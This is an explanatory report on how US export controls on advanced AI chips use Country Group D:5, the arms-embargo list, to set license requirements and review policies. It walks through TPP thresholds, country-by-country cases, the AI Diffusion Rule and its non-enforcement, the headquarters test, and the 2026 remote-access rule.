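# Country Group D:5 and the reach of US advanced-chip export controls

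## What Country Group D:5 is and which chips the rules control

Country Group D:5 is the list, in the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), of countries under a US arms embargo. The EAR are the US rules on exports of civilian and "dual-use" goods, software and technology, where "dual-use" means having both civilian and military uses. In August 2026 the list had 22 countries, including China, Russia and Iran. Since October 2023, the US government has also used the list to identify countries to which it generally refuses to allow exports of the most powerful AI chips.

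The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an agency of the Commerce Department, writes and enforces the EAR. The State Department licenses weapons under a separate set of rules, the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR). An August rule from the State Department (2025) explains that the ITAR cover the "defense articles" on the US Munitions List, and that the EAR cover everything else unless another agency has exclusive jurisdiction over it. Nvidia's data-center processors therefore come under the EAR. BIS also controls the "reexport" of these chips from one foreign country to another and their transfer within a foreign country. Under the foreign direct product rule, it controls even goods that have never been in the United States, if their makers used certain US technology, software or equipment. Without that rule, the EAR would not cover many of the chips that factories in Taiwan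 ship directly to Asian buyers.

### License requirements and review policies

Every export under the EAR raises two questions: does it need a license, and if so, how will BIS judge the application?

Whether an export needs a license depends on what the item is, where it is going, who will get it and what they will do with it. Most civilian goods can go to most places without a license. If a license is required, the exporter may still be able to use a license exception, a standing permission for transactions that meet set conditions. Otherwise, the exporter has to apply for a license.

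Whether BIS grants a license depends on which of three main review policies applies. Under a presumption of approval, BIS grants the license unless it finds a reason not to. Under case-by-case review, it weighs the facts of the transaction without a presumption either way. Under a presumption of denial, it refuses unless the applicant shows a reason to grant. The same chip can therefore require a license for export to two countries, with BIS granting it routinely for one and almost never for the other.

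### Which chips

The Commerce Control List, the EAR's catalog of controlled items, gives each type of item a number. AI chips come under 3A090. Computers and circuit boards containing them come under 4A090, and products that belong in some other category but contain such chips, or match their performance, carry a ".z" at the end of their usual number. Together these are the advanced computing items. (BIS's newest rules call them "advanced SI" items, since a 2026 executive order replaced "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" in the agencies' vocabulary.)

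What puts a chip in 3A090 is mainly its total processing performance, or TPP:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is the chip's theoretical peak rate of multiply-accumulate operations, in trillions per second. A multiply-accumulate operation multiplies two numbers and adds the result to a running total, and neural networks consist largely of such steps. The factor of 2 counts the multiplication and the addition separately. Chipmakers count them the same way on their data sheets, so one can multiply the advertised trillions of operations per second by the bit length, which is the number of binary digits in each number. If a chip works at several bit lengths, the highest result counts.

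The second measure is performance density, which is TPP divided by the area, in square millimeters, of the chip's advanced logic silicon. It covers smaller chips that are each below the TPP limit but that a buyer could combine. A chip falls under 3A090 if it meets the criteria in any row of this table.

| Entry | TPP | Performance density |
|---|---|---|
| 3A090.a | 4,800 or more | any |
| 3A090.a | 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more |
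| 3A090.b | 2,400 to under 4,800 | 1.6 to under 5.92 |
| 3A090.b | 1,600 or more | 3.2 to under 5.92 |

Nvidia's H100, launched in 2022, performs about 1,979 trillion eight-bit operations per second in its fastest version. Nvidia also advertises twice that rate for calculations that skip zeros, but the EAR count only the ordinary "dense" rate. The chip's TPP is 1,979 × 8, or about 15,800, more than three times the 4,800 threshold. The TPP is the same at sixteen bits, because the chip runs half as fast on numbers twice as long. The H100's silicon measures 814 square millimeters, so its performance density is about 19, and it would fall under 3A090.a by either test.

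Chips not designed or marketed for data centers fall outside both entries if their TPP is below 4,800. This excludes most gaming cards, but Nvidia's RTX 4090 has a TPP of about 5,300, so it is a 3A090.a item regardless of how its owner uses it.

### The country groups

The EAR sort the world's countries in a table, Bureau of Industry and Security's *Supplement No. 1 to Part 740*. Part 740 deals with license exceptions, and the groups' traditional use is to settle who may benefit from them. Group A holds members of the international export-control arrangements and other favored partners. Group B is a long general list. Group C is empty. Group E holds countries the US regards as supporters of terrorism or has put under a unilateral embargo. Group D, for countries that raise a particular concern, has five columns:

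- D:1, national security
- D:2, nuclear weapons
- D:3, chemical and biological weapons
- D:4, missile technology
- D:5, US arms embargoes

A country can be marked in several columns, even in groups that seem to conflict. Israel, for example, is in both A and D. For chips, columns D:1, D:4 and D:5 trigger the license requirement, and only D:5 also brings the presumption of denial.

As of August 2026, the members of D:5 were Afghanistan, Belarus, Burma (Myanmar), the Central African Republic, China, the Democratic Republic of the Congo, Cuba, Eritrea, Haiti, Iran, Iraq, North Korea, Lebanon, Libya, Nicaragua, Russia, Somalia, South Sudan, Sudan, Syria, Venezuela and Zimbabwe.

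The State Department, not BIS, chooses the countries in Group D:5. According to a footnote to the table, the D:5 column comes from 22 CFR 126.1, the section of the ITAR that lists the countries to which State will not approve arms exports, and from State's notices about embargoes. Under the same footnote, State's list "shall be controlling" if the two lists differ, so an exporter who relies on the D:5 column alone can get the law wrong.

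The State Department's list includes some countries under a blanket policy of denial and others under a denial policy with specific exceptions. The 2012 text, Code of Federal Regulations' *Prohibited exports, imports, and sales to or from certain countries*, allowed case-by-case licenses for the Afghan government, the UN force in Lebanon and Haitian security units, among others. D:5 includes both kinds of countries, which is why it has 22 members while the Associated Press report in Naharnet, *US removes Syria from arms export ban* (2026), counts only seven countries still under the policy of denial: Belarus, China, Cuba, Iran, Myanmar, North Korea and Venezuela. Russia is not among the seven, but it is under a US arms embargo, as Fenwick's *Regulatory Impact of Arms Embargo Country Designations* notes, and it is in D:5.

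The grounds for listing vary too. Some entries carry out UN Security Council embargoes, some follow from a terrorism designation, and others reflect US policy toward a particular government. None of these grounds relates to computing, which is why critics say the list fits AI chips badly. The list also changes over time. Vietnam, Sri Lanka, Fiji, Liberia and Côte d'Ivoire were in the 2012 text, but none is in D:5 today.

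### Where the two lists part ways

Cambodia shows how the footnote works for both additions and removals. BIS put the country in D:5 after State imposed an embargo, citing broader concerns about Chinese military influence in Cambodia, corruption and human rights abuses. In late October 2025 the White House announced the end of the embargo, and on November 7 State removed Cambodia from § 126.1. BIS did not delete the X from its own table until February 3, 2026. In its notice, *Conforming Change to the Export Administration Regulations for Cambodia* (2026), BIS held that Cambodia had been "effectively removed" from D:5 in November, even though the X was still in the table. Exporters were therefore expected to know that the table had been wrong for almost three months.

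Cambodia is no longer in Country Group D:5, but it is still in D:1. An H100 bound for Phnom Penh therefore still needs a license, though BIS no longer presumes that it will deny the application. Geopolitechs' newsletter article *Cambodia being removed from EAR Group D:5 and the Geopolitics in it* describes the change as a clear loosening that extends to AI chips, which is right about the review policy but could mislead readers about the license requirement. BIS expected the more favorable review policy to bring in about 100 more applications a year, for items of all kinds.

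Ethiopia is the reverse case, a country that was on State's list but not in BIS's table. State added it in November 2021, during the war in Tigray. According to Arnold & Porter's *State Department Terminates ITAR Arms Embargo on Ethiopia* (2026), the embargo barred licenses for the country's military, security and intelligence bodies. BIS's tables of January 2024 and August 2026 both place Ethiopia in Group B, with no D:5 mark. Read literally, the footnote would have put Ethiopia in D:5 anyway. BIS may have thought an embargo on certain government bodies was not an embargo on the country, but the footnote doesn't make that distinction, and a company selling chips to an Ethiopian data center in 2024 would have had good reason to ask whether D:5 applied. The question matters much less now. According to Goren and O'Casey's *From Denial to Due Diligence* (2026), State ended the embargo on May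 11, 2026, and left the formal deletion from § 126.1 to a later rule.

BIS's table and State's list still differ on Cyprus, though the mismatch does no harm at present. Cyprus had a D:5 mark in the January 2024 table, printed in the Code of Federal Regulations (2024), but by August 2026 it had no row in Group D. State suspends its arms embargo on Cyprus one fiscal year at a time rather than ending it. The State Department's *Amendment to the International Traffic in Arms Regulations* (2025) covered the year to September 30, 2026, and Cyprus Mail's *Cyprus welcomes US renewal of arms embargo exemption* (2026) reported the renewal for the following year. If the suspension lapsed, State's list would control again, and Cyprus would return to D:5 even if BIS did not change its table.

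Venezuela is clearly in Country Group D:5. BIS marks it in all five columns of Group D, and it is one of the seven countries under the State Department's blanket policy of denial.

Syria's membership is the one real uncertainty in late 2026. The State Department rescinded Syria's designation as a state sponsor of terrorism in August, but Steptoe's *US Rescinds Syria's State Sponsor of Terrorism Designation* noted that the country was then still in both § 126.1 and D:5. On October 1, State moved Syria from automatic refusal to case-by-case review. The Associated Press and Bureaucracy Times' *Federal Register Watch* (2026) both describe this as Syria's removal from the list of countries under blanket denial, which does not settle whether Syria still has its own entry elsewhere in § 126.1, as Lebanon and Libya do. If it does, it is still in D:5. If it does not, it left D:5 that day, by the reasoning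 BIS applied to Cambodia, and the group has 21 members. The answer matters little for chips as long as separate EAR controls on Syria remain. Covington's *US Commerce Department Eases Export Control Restrictions for Syria* (2025) stressed that BIS had relaxed those controls without lifting the trade embargo.

### Nicaragua

In January 2024, Nicaragua was in Group B and had no mark in Group D. An exporter could ship a 3A090 chip to a buyer in Managua without a destination-based license. In March 2024, the State Department added Nicaragua to § 126.1, citing repression at home and growing security ties with Russia, and BIS moved the country into Group D with a D:5 mark.

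The State Department's decision was about weapons, but the October 2023 chip rules already applied to D:5 countries. The decision therefore took Nicaragua from no license requirement for AI chips to a requirement with a presumption of denial. It also brought companies headquartered in Nicaragua under the rules, wherever they operate. No finding was needed that Nicaragua was building AI systems or that anyone was smuggling chips through it. The practical effect was surely tiny, because Nicaraguan buyers could have wanted few such chips, but the mechanism would work the same way for a country with a large data-center industry.

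### Macau and Hong Kong

The chip rules nearly always use the phrase "Country Group D:5 or Macau." The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), the November 2026 rule on rented computing power, uses it throughout. Macau has been a Chinese special administrative region since 1999, but the EAR treat it as a separate destination, and its row in the table is marked for D:1, D:3 and D:4 but not D:5. The rules name Macau because a rule that covered only D:5 would presume denial for a buyer in Zhuhai but not for one across the border in Macau, and a Chinese firm could change its standing by moving its head office a few miles.

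Hong Kong has no row of its own, so it needs no such treatment. BIS stopped treating it as a separate destination in December 2020, after the US government concluded that the territory was no longer sufficiently autonomous. Under the EAR, an export to Hong Kong is now an export to China, so every D:5 rule applies.

### Why the list matters chiefly for China

The chip rules add little for several D:5 countries, because other controls already restricted exports to them. An H100 shipped to Russia or Iran, for example, would need a license even without the chip rules. The Treasury Department runs comprehensive embargoes on Cuba and Iran. Nearly all exports to North Korea except food and medicine need a license. Since 2022 the EAR have required a license for every item on the Commerce Control List that goes to Russia or Belarus, and BIS refuses almost all applications.

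Most of the others, such as Eritrea, Haiti, South Sudan and the Central African Republic, have little or no AI industry. China has large AI companies that want these chips and can pay for them, and it is not under a general US embargo. The arms embargo on China dates from the suppression of the Tiananmen protests in 1989, and for more than three decades it coexisted with an enormous civilian trade in electronics, including Nvidia's processors.

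## The arms-embargo list as the boundary: the rules of 2022 to 2025

BIS's first rule on AI chips, in October 2022, covered only China. A year later, BIS extended the controls to Country Group D:5, the arms-embargo list, and to groups D:1 and D:4, because it had come to think that chips were reaching Chinese companies through other countries.

### The case BIS made

In the preamble to its October 2023 rule on advanced computing, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2023) justified the controls by arguing that AI models trained on advanced chips can help a military design better weapons, including weapons of mass destruction, and speed up its planning, logistics and decisions. It was concerned about uses such as automatic target recognition, cyberattacks and guidance for hypersonic weapons. It believed that China wanted the chips in order to overtake the US military and could not yet make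 them at home.

BIS restricted sales to all of China, rather than only to its armed forces, because of "military-civil fusion", China's policy of using civilian technology for military ends. BIS told one commenter that this policy made it much harder for exporters and officials to identify sales that were only for civilian use. Another commenter objected that Chinese weapons mostly run on older chips made in China, which US controls can do little about. BIS granted that this might be true of certain weapons, but not of hypersonic missiles or the supercomputers that help design advanced arms. BIS's case therefore depends more on the weapons China could develop with better computers than on those it already has.

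BIS justified extending the controls beyond China as a way to prevent diversion, in which chips are passed on to places or users not authorized to receive them. It cited public reports that Chinese companies were buying controlled chips through foreign subsidiaries and using data centers outside China. It wanted to close off routes through third countries, especially those with commercial and research ties to China in AI. BIS explained its choice of these particular country groups only by noting that their members were already in them because of national security concerns, missile technology concerns or an arms embargo.

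That explains fairly well why BIS would want to see an application before chips go to Vietnam or Kazakhstan, but not why it should presume denial for Haiti or Eritrea, since all the evidence in the preamble concerns China. BIS could have argued that a government that will not sell a country weapons has little reason to sell it the means of designing them. It could also have said that using an existing list spared it the work of drawing up and defending a new one, but it made neither argument in the rule.

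### China, then Macau

The October 7, 2022, rule created the entries for AI chips and the computers containing them, and required a license to send these items to China. It also restricted supplies for Chinese supercomputers and for Chinese factories making advanced chips.

BIS added Macau, which the original rules had left out, in January 2023. According to a summary on LexBlog (2023), the reasoning was that Macau has some autonomy in trade but is part of China, so buyers there might pass the chips on to the mainland. The January rule extended nearly the whole package to Macau, including the restrictions on chipmaking equipment and on work by US persons. BIS could act on the potential for diversion and didn't have to show that anyone had smuggled chips through Macau. Nine months later, it applied the same reasoning to dozens of countries.

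### Where chips need a license, and where BIS presumes denial

The October 2023 rule took effect on November 17 of that year. It replaced "China and Macau" with two areas, one inside the other.

The license requirement covers every destination in Country Groups D:1, D:4 or D:5, unless the destination is also in A:5 or A:6, the columns for close allies and other favored partners. Israel, for example, is in D:4 but is exempt because it is also in A:6. BIS applies a presumption of denial only to D:5 countries and Macau. For the remaining destinations, such as Vietnam, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, it presumes approval unless the buyer or its ultimate parent is headquartered in a D:5 country or Macau.

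For most destinations outside D:5, the rule works more like an inspection than a ban. The exporter has to tell BIS who is buying, and BIS can ask questions before the chips leave. BIS expected only about 200 more applications a year and noted that its 2022 forecast of 1,700 had been too high.

BIS reviewed license applications for D:5 countries with a presumption of denial. It kept this policy for data-center chips to China until January 2026, when *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) changed it for certain chips.

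### One chip, four cities

Suppose that in December 2023 an exporter wants to send an H100 to a local company in each of four cities. The buyers in Hanoi and Berlin have no parent company in a D:5 country or Macau, and none of the four buyers is on a US blacklist.

| Destination | Relevant status | License needed? | Review policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shanghai | China is in D:5 | Yes | Presumption of denial |
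| Macau | In D:1 and D:4, and named in the rule | Yes | Presumption of denial |
| Hanoi | Vietnam is in D:1 but not D:5 | Yes | Presumption of approval |
| Berlin | Germany is in A:5 and not in Group D | No | None |

A year earlier, only the Shanghai shipment would have needed a license under the chip rules. The Macau shipment would have needed one from January 2023, and the Hanoi shipment from November of that year.

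Without the words "or Macau" in the rule, BIS would review the Macau application as it reviews the one for Hanoi. If the buyer in Berlin were a subsidiary of a Chinese firm, the exporter would need a license, and BIS would presume denial, as it does for Shanghai.

### Supercomputers, chip factories and their equipment

The requirements in the table apply to the chip. BIS also uses end-use controls, which depend on what the exporter knows the buyer will do. These can require a license for goods that would otherwise not need one.

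One license requirement concerns supercomputers, which the EAR define as systems capable of at least 100 petaflops at 64-bit precision, or 200 at 32-bit, within a space of 41,600 cubic feet. (A petaflop is a thousand trillion calculations per second.) Another concerns factories that make "advanced-node" chips, which for processors are roughly the 16/14-nanometer generation or newer. If an exporter knows that an item will help develop or produce chips at such a factory, the item needs a license even if it is an ordinary spare part. If the exporter knows that a factory makes chips but not how advanced they are, the requirement still covers the equipment, materials, software and technology in the control list's electronics category.

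In October 2023 BIS extended these controls from China and Macau to all D:5 countries and Macau. It did not add D:1 or D:4, so the controls still did not cover a supercomputer project in Vietnam. BIS described much of the extension as a "conforming change" to match the wider country scope elsewhere in the rule, and cited no supercomputer or advanced chip factory in any D:5 country other than China. It also extended the parallel restriction on US persons to the same countries. That restriction covers Americans who ship or service goods for advanced chip factories, even if the goods are foreign.

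A companion rule issued the same day required licenses for specified chipmaking machines going to D:5 countries or Macau, and for items that would help companies there build such machines themselves. The second requirement was included because a ban on finished machines would achieve little if China could import the parts and assemble its own.

The presumption of denial has exceptions here. Under the end-use controls section, as the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) worded it after April 2024, BIS presumes approval if the end user is headquartered in the United States or an A:5 or A:6 country and no D:5 or Macau company owns a majority of it. A South Korean company's factory in China could therefore expect a more favorable license review than a Chinese company's factory.

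The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) reviews other license applications case by case, including those for the less powerful AI chips and for equipment that has a foreign equivalent outside the US license requirement. In its April 2024 rule, *Implementation of Additional Export Controls*, BIS explained that refusing a license may do nothing for national security if the buyer can get a machine that does the same job elsewhere. A foreign product that competes for the same customers counts as equivalent only if it performs the same function.

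### Exceptions for weaker chips, and the April 2024 corrections

The October 2023 rule created a license exception, Notified Advanced Computing (NAC), that let exporters ship some 3A090 chips without a full license application. It covered the less powerful data-center chips in 3A090.b and chips above the 3A090.a threshold that are not designed or marketed for data centers. Nvidia's RTX 4090 gaming card was eligible, but its H100 was not. To send an eligible chip to China under NAC, the exporter had to notify BIS at least 25 days ahead, and BIS could then require a license. BIS expected about 3,000 notifications a year.

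In April 2024 BIS split the NAC exception in two. NAC still covered exports that require notice, mainly those to D:5 countries and Macau. A new exception, Advanced Computing Authorized (ACA), covered exports of the same weaker chips to other D:1 and D:4 countries without notice. It also covered transfers within a country. BIS pointed out that other parts of the EAR still ruled out using either exception for more heavily sanctioned countries (Russia, Belarus, Iran, Cuba and Syria), so NAC was useful mainly for China, even though it was written for D:5 as a whole.

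BIS also issued a temporary general license, valid until the end of 2025, that let companies with plants in Group D countries keep assembling, testing and distributing advanced chips there. A company could use it only if neither its headquarters nor its ultimate parent was in a D:5 country or Macau, and only for chips that would be used outside the restricted countries. Without the general license, a Western company that tested its processors in Vietnam would have needed an individual license to send them there, even if all of them were then going to Texas.

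The April rule also repaired a mistake that had loosened controls. Some computers already needed a license for every country except Canada, on general national-security grounds. When BIS gave computers containing AI chips their own ".z" entries in October 2023, it accidentally left them with only the new requirement for D:1, D:4 and D:5. From November 2023 to April 2024, a computer of this kind could therefore go to Germany without a license *because* it contained a powerful AI chip. BIS acknowledged that this would "in essence implement a decontrol" and put the older requirements back. (The H100 in the example above is a chip under 3A090, not a computer, so the mistake did not affect it.)

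### High-bandwidth memory

In December 2024 BIS applied the D:5 boundary to high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips that sit beside an AI processor and feed it data. A Chinese company that designed its own processor would still need HBM, and the leading suppliers were South Korean and American.

BIS created an entry, 3A090.c, for high-bandwidth memory (HBM) with a bandwidth density above 2 gigabytes per second per square millimeter. The entry required a license for D:5 countries and Macau, with a presumption of denial. A license exception allowed some sales of memory with a bandwidth density below 3.3, under conditions meant to stop the buyer from stockpiling it. The entry covers HBM sold separately, while memory packaged with a processor generally follows the rules for the processor.

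Unlike the AI chip rule, the HBM rule did not extend the license requirement to the rest of D:1 and D:4. A Vietnamese buyer therefore needed a license for an H100 but not for HBM alone. This may be because few companies can use HBM bought separately, since they need a processor to pair it with and a plant that can package the two together.

The same rule extended US controls to certain chipmaking machines built abroad and bound for D:5 countries or Macau. BIS exempted exports from a separate list of countries that included Japan and the Netherlands, which had their own controls.

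### Chips made outside the United States

For chips made abroad, as most of Nvidia's processors are, these license requirements generally depend on the foreign direct product rule. The version of that rule for advanced computing has a country scope of its own, which BIS has widened several times:

- October 2022: China.
- January 2023: China and Macau.
- November 2023: D:1, D:4 and D:5 countries not also in A:5 or A:6, and anywhere in the world if a company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in a D:5 country or Macau was a party to the deal.
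- January 2025: all destinations, whoever the buyer is. BIS kept this worldwide scope in its November 2026 rule.

Worldwide jurisdiction makes a foreign-made chip subject to the EAR wherever it goes, though not every shipment needs a license. BIS can therefore set license requirements for new destinations without first extending its jurisdiction.

A contract chipmaker may not know what its customer has designed, so in October 2023 BIS added a warning sign to its compliance guidance. If a customer headquartered in a D:5 country or Macau orders a product with more than 50 billion transistors and high-bandwidth memory, the chipmaker should assume that the order may require a license until it establishes otherwise.

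Commenters had warned that wide jurisdiction would drive foreign manufacturers to design US technology out of their products. BIS declined to narrow its foreign direct product rules but promised to watch for the problem.

BIS extended the supercomputer end-use control to D:5 but left the supercomputer foreign direct product rule limited to China and Macau. A model certificate for suppliers gave the rule's scope as D:5 and Macau, and BIS corrected the certificate in April 2024 without changing the rule. For a supercomputer in a D:5 country other than China, the control therefore covered US-made parts but not the full range of foreign-made parts it covered for one in China or Macau.

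### The AI Diffusion Rule

Malaysia was not in D:1, D:4 or D:5, so under the October 2023 rule an exporter could send any number of H100s there without a license, as long as the buyer had no parent company in a D:5 country or Macau and the exporter knew of no plan to pass the chips on. In January 2025, in the last week of the Biden administration, BIS abandoned country groups as the test for where the most powerful chips need a license.

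The AI Diffusion Rule required authorization to send such chips anywhere in the world. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg summarize BIS's stated aim as keeping the technology from malicious actors while giving access to countries and companies that accepted safety and security conditions. Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule* describes the rule as a system of tiers. Eighteen allies, including Australia, Canada and the United Kingdom, faced almost no restriction. Most other countries faced caps on the number of chips they could receive, which they or their suppliers could raise by meeting security and reporting standards. D:5 countries and Macau still faced a presumption of denial, so the arms-embargo list continued to affect licensing decisions even though it no longer determined where a license was necessary.

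The rule also covered the "weights" of the most advanced AI models, which are the numbers a model learns in training. Someone could copy them without moving any chips. Akin's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance* lists this among the rule's changes, along with new license exceptions.

BIS created the worldwide requirement by rewriting existing text. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) later explained that the rule had moved the most powerful chips from the 2023 end-use control on companies from D:5 countries and Macau to the new worldwide requirement. When a new administration decided not to enforce the rule, companies asked whether the 2023 requirement had lapsed with it. A year later, BIS answered that it had not (Holland & Knight, 2026).

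### The decision not to enforce it

On May 13, 2025, two days before companies had to start complying with most of the rule, the Commerce Department announced that it would not enforce the rule. In its press release, the department called the policy behind the rule "ill-conceived and counterproductive" and promised a formal rescission and a replacement. The rule stayed in the Code of Federal Regulations pending the rescission.

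Senator Elizabeth Warren asked the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress, whether the announcement was a rule. If so, the Congressional Review Act required Commerce to submit it to Congress before it could take effect. GAO concluded in *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (May 12, 2026) that the announcement was a rule.

Commerce had argued that the press release was only the first step in a longer process, and that courts do not treat such steps as final. GAO accepted this argument for the planned rescission, for which Commerce had not yet taken the necessary steps. GAO rejected it for the decision not to enforce, which applied to everyone and was not a draft or a proposal open to comment. GAO added that the court test Commerce cited determines when a private party can sue, not when Congress can review a policy.

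Commerce also argued that it had merely told the public how it would use its enforcement discretion. It cited earlier GAO decisions on immigration enforcement, including one on a Justice Department policy of prosecuting everyone who crossed the border illegally. GAO answered that those policies had left people's legal duties unchanged, whereas Commerce was acting as if the Diffusion Rule's duties no longer existed. Commerce had also told GAO that non-enforcement would have a "significant positive impact on the marketplace and third parties", which is hard to reconcile with the claim that the policy was an internal matter.

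GAO cannot strike down an agency's policy, and BIS did not begin enforcing the Diffusion Rule. But Pillsbury concluded that the rule was still law and that no legally valid action had excused exporters from complying. Under the published regulations, shipping an H100 to Berlin now required a license or a license exception. In practice, exporters relied on a press release saying that BIS would not enforce the rule.

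That lasted until November 2026, when BIS formally rescinded the rule. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC Design* (2026) reports that BIS restored the license requirement for D:1, D:4 and D:5.

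## Following the company and the computing power beyond the listed countries

A Chinese company can use an AI chip without bringing it into China. It can buy chips through a subsidiary in Singapore or rent time on chips owned by a Malaysian data center, and its engineers in Hangzhou can use them over the internet. A control based only on the chip's destination doesn't cover either arrangement. John Moolenaar, chairman of the Select Committee on the CCP, said in the committee's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026) that China had exploited such loopholes for years.

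BIS has responded by applying license requirements to companies as well as countries. It began in 2023 with Chinese companies that buy chips abroad. In January 2025 it tightened the checks on companies that have chips made for them, and in November 2026 it extended the controls to companies that rent chips.

### The headquarters test

Since November 17, 2023, exporters have needed a license to supply advanced computing items to any company that is headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in a D:5 country or Macau, wherever the company operates. The ultimate parent is the company at the top of the chain of ownership, so if a Shenzhen firm owns a Cayman firm that owns a Luxembourg firm, the Luxembourg firm counts as Chinese.

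BIS first put the headquarters test in § 744.23(a)(3) of the EAR, among the controls that depend on who receives an item and how they will use it. In January 2025, the AI Diffusion Rule moved the test for the most powerful chips, and for computers containing them, to § 742.6 as part of its worldwide license requirement. When BIS decided in May 2025 not to enforce the Diffusion Rule, exporters began to ask whether the headquarters test still applied.

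BIS answered a year later, in its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026), dated May 31. The test still applied because it was older than the Diffusion Rule, and BIS had only stopped enforcing what that rule added. An exporter could therefore ignore the worldwide requirement when selling to a German buyer with a German parent, but not if the parent was Chinese. On June 17, BIS's *Frequently Asked Questions about Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements* (2026) confirmed that the guidance also covered ".z" items, which contain the chips but belong to other categories of the control list.

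Tech Times' *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (2026) suggested that Chinese firms might have bought Nvidia's Blackwell chips without licenses during an 18-month gap. It also cited a Bloomberg report that Trump administration officials disputed whether a gap had ever existed. Any gap was shorter than 18 months, since the guidance came less than 17 months after the Diffusion Rule and less than 13 after the decision not to enforce it. BIS also has the stronger legal argument, because § 742.6 as printed required a license for every destination, including for Chinese subsidiaries. But exporters had reason to be unsure which parts of the printed rule BIS had promised not to enforce. Morrison Foerster describes a continuing lack of clarity about the parts of the Diffusion Rule that had restated earlier policy.

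The guidance allowed "bona fide" data-center operators that already had the chips to continue using, storing, servicing or disposing of them "until further notice", provided their activities otherwise complied with the EAR. This relief did not cover new purchases or excuse sellers for past violations. BIS pointed readers to its procedure for voluntarily disclosing violations, which suggests it thought some sales in the intervening year had broken the law.

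### A Singapore subsidiary

Suppose a Shanghai company that isn't on any US blacklist owns a subsidiary in Singapore. The subsidiary wants to buy 1,000 H100s for its own data center there, and the chips will stay in Singapore.

| Date of sale | License needed? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Early November 2023 | No | The chip rules covered only China and Macau |
| December 2023 | Yes | The parent's headquarters, under § 744.23(a)(3) |
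| December 2025 | Yes | The parent's headquarters, now under § 742.6, though some exporters doubted it |
| December 2026 | Yes | The parent's headquarters, and Singapore's addition to the license requirement in November 2026 |

If the Shanghai company instead rented the same 1,000 chips from an independent Singaporean operator, the headquarters test would usually not apply, because the buyer would be Singaporean. Until November 2026, the operator could receive the chips without a license and sell the computing time to the Shanghai company.

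The test also depends on identifying a parent company. If five Chinese investors each own a fifth of a company run from Singapore, none of them is obviously its parent. And if a Chinese startup actually moves its head office to Singapore and leaves no parent in China, it should pass the test even if its founders and most of its customers are Chinese.

### The 50% rule for affiliates

BIS's Affiliates Rule of September 2025 also applies across borders based on ownership, and is easy to confuse with the headquarters test. It extends the restrictions on blacklisted companies, such as those on BIS's Entity List, to any company in which they own 50% or more, alone or together.

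The Affiliates Rule and the headquarters test cover different companies. The Affiliates Rule would not apply to the Singapore subsidiary above, because its parent is not blacklisted. It would apply to a Dubai joint venture owned equally by a blacklisted Chinese company and an Emirati one, even though the venture might well pass the headquarters test. The Affiliates Rule also extends the owner's restrictions to the affiliate, which for many listed companies means everything subject to the EAR, while the headquarters test concerns advanced computing items.

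The Affiliates Rule has been suspended for most of the time since it was issued. BIS suspended it for a year in November 2025, and it was due to return on November 9, 2026. BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) postponed its return until January 10, 2027, without giving a reason. DIGITIMES's *US-China trade truce gains breathing room* (2026) treats the extension as part of the US-China trade truce. The suspension does not affect the headquarters test.

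### Chips made to order

A company that can design its own processor does not need to buy one from Nvidia. It can have a foundry (a contract chipmaker) make the chip and an outsourced assembly and test company (OSAT) package it. The headquarters test applies to these chips too, but the foundry may not know how powerful the finished product will be or who is behind the order.

BIS's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (January 2025) shifted the burden of proof to foundries and OSATs. They now have to presume that any logic chip of roughly the 16/14-nanometer generation or newer is a 3A090.a data-center chip, and get a license wherever such a chip would need one, unless they can show otherwise. They can rely on the designer's status if BIS has approved the designer or the designer qualifies as "authorized", which depends partly on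 where it and its parent are headquartered. For other designers, the January rule let the foundry or an approved OSAT overcome the presumption by packaging the chip itself, outside the D:5 countries and Macau, and attesting that the chip has fewer than 30 billion transistors. Ordinary phone and laptop processors could qualify this way, but large AI chips have too many transistors.

In November 2026 BIS cut back these alternatives for designers in places where AI chips need a license. Morrison Foerster notes that the affected alternatives depend on where the designer is located or where its ultimate parent is headquartered. A small design firm in Singapore or Malaysia can therefore face closer scrutiny even if it has no Chinese owners.

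The apparent step back from following the company to following the place addresses a weakness in the headquarters test. That test works badly against a company that exists only on paper, since its registered head office is in Singapore and its real owner appears nowhere. Lee Hyung-doo (2026), in South Korea's *Electronic Times*, says the change targets such paper companies. Lee also reports that chipmakers had used the approved-OSAT route to process orders from third-country designers quickly, and that narrowing it could hurt Samsung's foundry business and Korean packaging companies.

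### Renting computing power

Before November 2026, a Chinese company could generally rent computing power from advanced chips it was not allowed to buy. The law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) traces this to a January 2009 advisory opinion, in which BIS concluded that the EAR did not cover providing computing capacity through the cloud. BIS confirmed that position in 2014. The EAR control the movement of goods, software and technology, and a customer who sends data to a server abroad and gets results back does not receive the chip.

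The new section, § 744.24, mostly works around that opinion. It controls the supply of the chips to the data center and makes a license depend on whom the data center will serve. It applies worldwide and covers AI chips, the computers containing them, and related software and technology, but not high-bandwidth memory sold separately.

The supplier needs a license if it has "knowledge", at the time of the transaction, that the data center will give a company from a D:5 country or Macau access to a significant volume of computing power. Which companies count depends on the headquarters test. Under the EAR, knowledge includes awareness of a high probability that this will happen, and BIS can infer that awareness from a supplier's deliberate avoidance of the facts. A distributor that never asks a data center about its customers could therefore still be found to have knowledge. The rule also covers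 indirect access, such as through computing time sold by a reseller.

**Volume.** "Significant" means more than 12,000,000 aggregate TPP. At about 15,800 for an H100:

12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 chips

The threshold is equivalent to 760 chips, or 95 standard servers of eight chips each. Because it is set in units of computing power, fewer chips are needed to reach it as chips improve. It takes roughly 330 of Nvidia's later B200 chips, each with a total processing performance (TPP) of about 36,000.

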